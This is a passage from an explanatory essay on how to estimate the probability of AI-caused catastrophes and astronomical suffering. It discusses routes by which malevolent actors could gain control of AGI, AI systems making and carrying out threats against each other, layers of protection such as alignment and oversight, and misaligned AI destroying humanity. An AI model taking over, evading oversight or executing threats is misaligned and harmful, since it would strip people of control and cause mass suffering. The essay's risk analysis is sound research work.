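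The near-miss route fits awkwardly into a list of steps because it depends on alignment partly succeeding. A commenter in the 2017 LessWrong discussion pictured the possible superintelligent systems as a landscape that is mostly a flat plain, where AI kills everyone without prolonged suffering. Well-aligned AI is a narrow peak, and a deep pit of nearly aligned systems surrounds it. The commenter said he would prefer the plain if the pit was more likely than the peak. Nobody has measured how wide the pit is, and a small error in a system's values could also have small effects.

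David Althaus argued in the same discussion that there are more routes to bad outcomes than to good ones. A very good future is conjunctive because it has to get rid of pain, boredom, loneliness, injustice and much else, while a terrible future is disjunctive because sadistic programmers, a totalitarian regime or any of several failures in AI safety could each produce one. This is a reasonable answer to the argument that good outcomes are likelier because civilisations aim for them. But it applies better to bad futures in general than to astronomical suffering, since most of the ways to miss a utopia may lead to futures with little value or disvalue. Althaus also added that his comparison holds only if all else is equal, which it isn't.

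The omission matters more when the product is small. Suppose the probabilities of the six steps multiply to 0.09%, as in the earlier illustration, and all other routes to an s-risk have a combined probability of 0.5% (also invented). If the routes don't overlap, the total is 0.59%, and the conflict scenario accounts for less than a sixth of it.

### Choices inside a single route

*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) describes how a catastrophe could begin with a malevolent person or group, meaning one that values punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake. A few conditions must hold, such as the development of AGI, but most of the branches give alternatives, beginning with "either".

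A malevolent actor could run the laboratory that builds the AI system, or gain control of a system that another laboratory built. In the first case, the laboratory could have been a serious competitor all along, or could have caught up with stolen information. In the second case, the actor could have legitimate access, through a senior job or a political institution with power over the laboratory, or could take control from outside.

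Buhler also includes actors whose preferences are only mildly malevolent and wouldn't cause a long-term catastrophe by themselves. That branch needs a further condition, such as an alignment error that makes the system's goals much worse than theirs. The breakdown therefore combines both kinds of model. A step in the chain can happen in several ways, some of which require further steps.

It contains no probabilities, but it is easy to see how the alternatives change the arithmetic. If there were six independent ways for a malevolent actor to get control, each with a 5% chance of working (invented numbers), the chance that at least one worked would be

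1 − 0.95^6 = 26%

Someone who described only one of the six, in convincing detail, would have put 5% into their chain.

The steps of the conflict scenario can also happen in more than one way. Bargaining can fail because of private information, because the parties can't rely on promises, or because they have made incompatible commitments. The probability of the fourth step has to include all three causes. Showing that AI systems will be able to prove what they know addresses only the first.

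The same people can also affect more than one route. Buhler suggests that a very similar breakdown could describe how malevolence makes conflict between AI systems more likely. A malevolent leader might build a system that harms others without making any threat, or one that makes cruel threats and refuses to settle. If the conflict estimate already includes such leaders, adding a separate probability for malevolence would count them twice.

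Listing many routes to a disaster can make it seem too likely. Suppose someone thinks of ten independent routes and gives each a modest 5% chance. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is then 40%. If the right figure for each was 0.5%, the true chance is only 4.9%. People who are reluctant to assign very low probabilities will overestimate the total more with every route they add. Similarly, people who are reluctant to assign very high probabilities will underestimate the chance that every step in a long chain happens.

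### When safety has several routes

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive instead of how it could be destroyed. Each of the four layers of protection described earlier is a way it could survive. Destruction still requires all four to fail, but sceptics now have to defend at least one way of surviving, and can't just point out that a story of disaster has many parts.

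An optimist who gives each of the four layers a 90% chance of success, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, while a pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets about 66%. Someone who trusts alignment most might get 21.6%, and someone who trusts a ban most might get about 48%. The pessimist's estimate is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their failure probabilities for each layer differ only by a factor of nine.

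The three philosophers think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that technical barriers or a ban keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, alignment and oversight together have to succeed in more than 75% of the remaining cases to keep the risk of destruction below 5%.

We can describe the conflict scenario in the same way. The world avoids it if one power takes control early, nobody with power cares about suffering, threateners prefer other threats, the parties settle, the threatener backs down, or the suffering stays below an astronomical scale. The probability of each escape, given that the earlier ones have failed, is 100% minus the probability of the corresponding step, so both descriptions should give the same overall probability. In practice they may not, because a person who doubts each step might also doubt each escape.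 Writing down both versions would reveal the contradiction if someone gave 40% to both an escape and its matching step.

The two models still differ in what happens by default. In *AI Survival Stories*, extremely powerful AI destroys humanity unless something prevents it. Svarc disputes this in *Defending Alignment*. He argues that states have goals that conflict with some people's interests, but we would need an account of how and why before concluding that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. He also notes that wanting some power doesn't mean always wanting more. A father needs some power to look after his children, but pursuing more isn't always in his interest.

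His objection applies even more to threats of suffering. AI systems might want to seize resources for almost any purpose, but they need a much more specific reason to create suffering, so the failure of one safeguard doesn't make suffering the default. Even if bargaining fails, a threatener won't carry out its threat unless it has committed to doing so, has a reputation to protect or wants revenge.

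In this model, a high probability that humanity survives also doesn't imply a low probability of an s-risk. Cappelen and colleagues mention a case in which humanity survives because several misaligned AI systems are locked in a stable conflict, which would satisfy the first step of the conflict scenario. They also treat hell as a possible special case of survival.

### One encounter or a thousand

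A small risk can become a large one if it recurs often enough. If the probability of disaster in each encounter is *p* and the encounters are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in *n* encounters is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 0.001 and *n* at 1,000, this gives 63%. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar argument about oversight that lasts thousands of years. Safety measures may be ahead of dangerous abilities most of the time, but new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone can control them. Over a long enough period, the risk from these episodes could add up to a high probability of destruction.

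It is often unclear whether estimates for the conflict scenario cover one encounter or the whole future. The earlier table of all six steps uses invented probabilities of 50%, 60%, 30%, 10%, 50% and 20%. The first two multiply to 30%, the probability of a world with several powerful systems, at least one of which cares about suffering. The last four multiply to 0.3%. If that 0.3% covers the whole future, the overall probability is 30% × 0.3%, or 0.09%. If it covers one encounter and there will be ten independent ones, the chance that at least one executed threat causes astronomical suffering in such a world is 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3%, and the overall probability rises to 30% × 3%, or about 0.9%.

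All the steps have to occur in the same encounter, so we should multiply their probabilities within one encounter before allowing for repetition. If we first converted each step separately into the chance that it happens at least once, we would wrongly include cases where bargaining fails in the third encounter and a threatener carries out a threat against a different target in the eighth.

But real encounters wouldn't be independent. The same two AI systems might negotiate thousands of times with the same goals, inspection methods and treaty. If the inspections and treaty work, they will probably keep working. Copies of one system could also meet many rivals and behave identically with all of them, so a thousand encounters would give us little more information than one.

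Uncertainty about the world has the same effect. If there is a 1% chance that AI systems bargain so badly that 10% of their encounters end in disaster, and a 99% chance that none do, the average risk per encounter is again 0.001. But the probability of at least one disaster in 1,000 encounters is only about 1%, because a disaster is practically certain if the systems bargain badly and impossible otherwise. Treating the encounters as independent would make the estimate 63 times too high.

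Experience can also reduce the risk. If the chance of disaster starts at 0.001 and falls by a tenth after each encounter, the chances add up to no more than 1%, however many encounters there are. Parties could learn which commitments are dangerous, agree on rules for later disputes, or merge into a singleton and end the series of encounters. But experience doesn't always help. A threatener might become more willing to act because it expects more targets, and two distant civilisations that meet for the first time may know nothing of what others have learned.

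The risk therefore depends on the number of substantially different opportunities for a disaster. A close rivalry on Earth might provide only a few, even if it involves millions of negotiations. A universe with many independent civilisations could provide far more, but we have no good estimate of how many of them would ever meet.

### Uncertain probabilities

So far each step has had a single probability, but few people would claim to know these probabilities precisely. Bates argues that this uncertainty makes a low risk of AI catastrophe more likely than most people realise. His method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. If a coin toss decided between ten billion alien civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

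To apply this to AI, Bates picked a random survey answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers together. He did this 5,000 times, treating each product as the risk in one possible world. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. His best estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean, the 5,000th root of all 5,000 results multiplied together. The ordinary average is much higher, perhaps around 15%.

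As a smaller example, suppose an event requires three things, and each one's probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5, independently of the others.

| Factors at 0.5 | Product | Chance of this case |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 12.5% | 1 in 8 |
| Two | 0.25% | 3 in 8 |
| One | 0.005% | 3 in 8 |
| None | 0.0001% | 1 in 8 |

Half the probability lies at 0.005% or below, so there is an even chance that the event is extremely unlikely. The average product is nevertheless about 1.7%. We get the same figure by averaging each factor first, since the average of 0.01 and 0.5 is 0.255 and

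0.255 × 0.255 × 0.255 = 0.0166

The geometric mean is only 0.035%, almost fifty times lower.

Calculating expected value requires the ordinary average, because the geometric mean would almost ignore the worlds where most of the damage happens. If 80,000 worlds were divided among the four cases according to their chances, the event would happen in about 1,327 of them. Of these, 1,250 would be among the 10,000 worlds where all three factors are high. A person who doesn't know which world they live in should therefore give the event a probability of 1.7%, even though it is much less likely than that in seven out of eight worlds.

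Likewise, uncertainty about the probabilities of the six steps doesn't by itself lower the overall probability we should use, as long as the uncertainties are independent. If they are correlated, the average overall probability can be higher or lower than the product of the steps' average probabilities. Bates acknowledges that his method is very sensitive to such correlations, and that his model considers only one AGI. Because the method chooses each answer separately, it combines one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment, and may produce forecasts that none of the 42 respondents would accept.

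A geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several forecasters' probabilities, but one tiny estimate can dominate it. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.001%, the geometric mean is 0.1%, while the ordinary average is about 5%. This matters a lot for s-risks, where one confident sceptic might put the probability at one in a billion.

Bates is more convincing when he recommends finding out which kind of world we live in. In the example with three factors, learning that one of them is 0.01 would lower the probability of the event from 1.7% to 0.065%, while learning that it is 0.5 would raise it to 3.3%. He thinks the most useful question for AI takeover is whether people could contain a system that tried to disempower them. For the conflict scenario, a good question is whether capable AI systems can reliably settle their disputes. Plausible answers range from almost always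 to not nearly often enough, and researchers can begin to test this before the stakes become astronomical.
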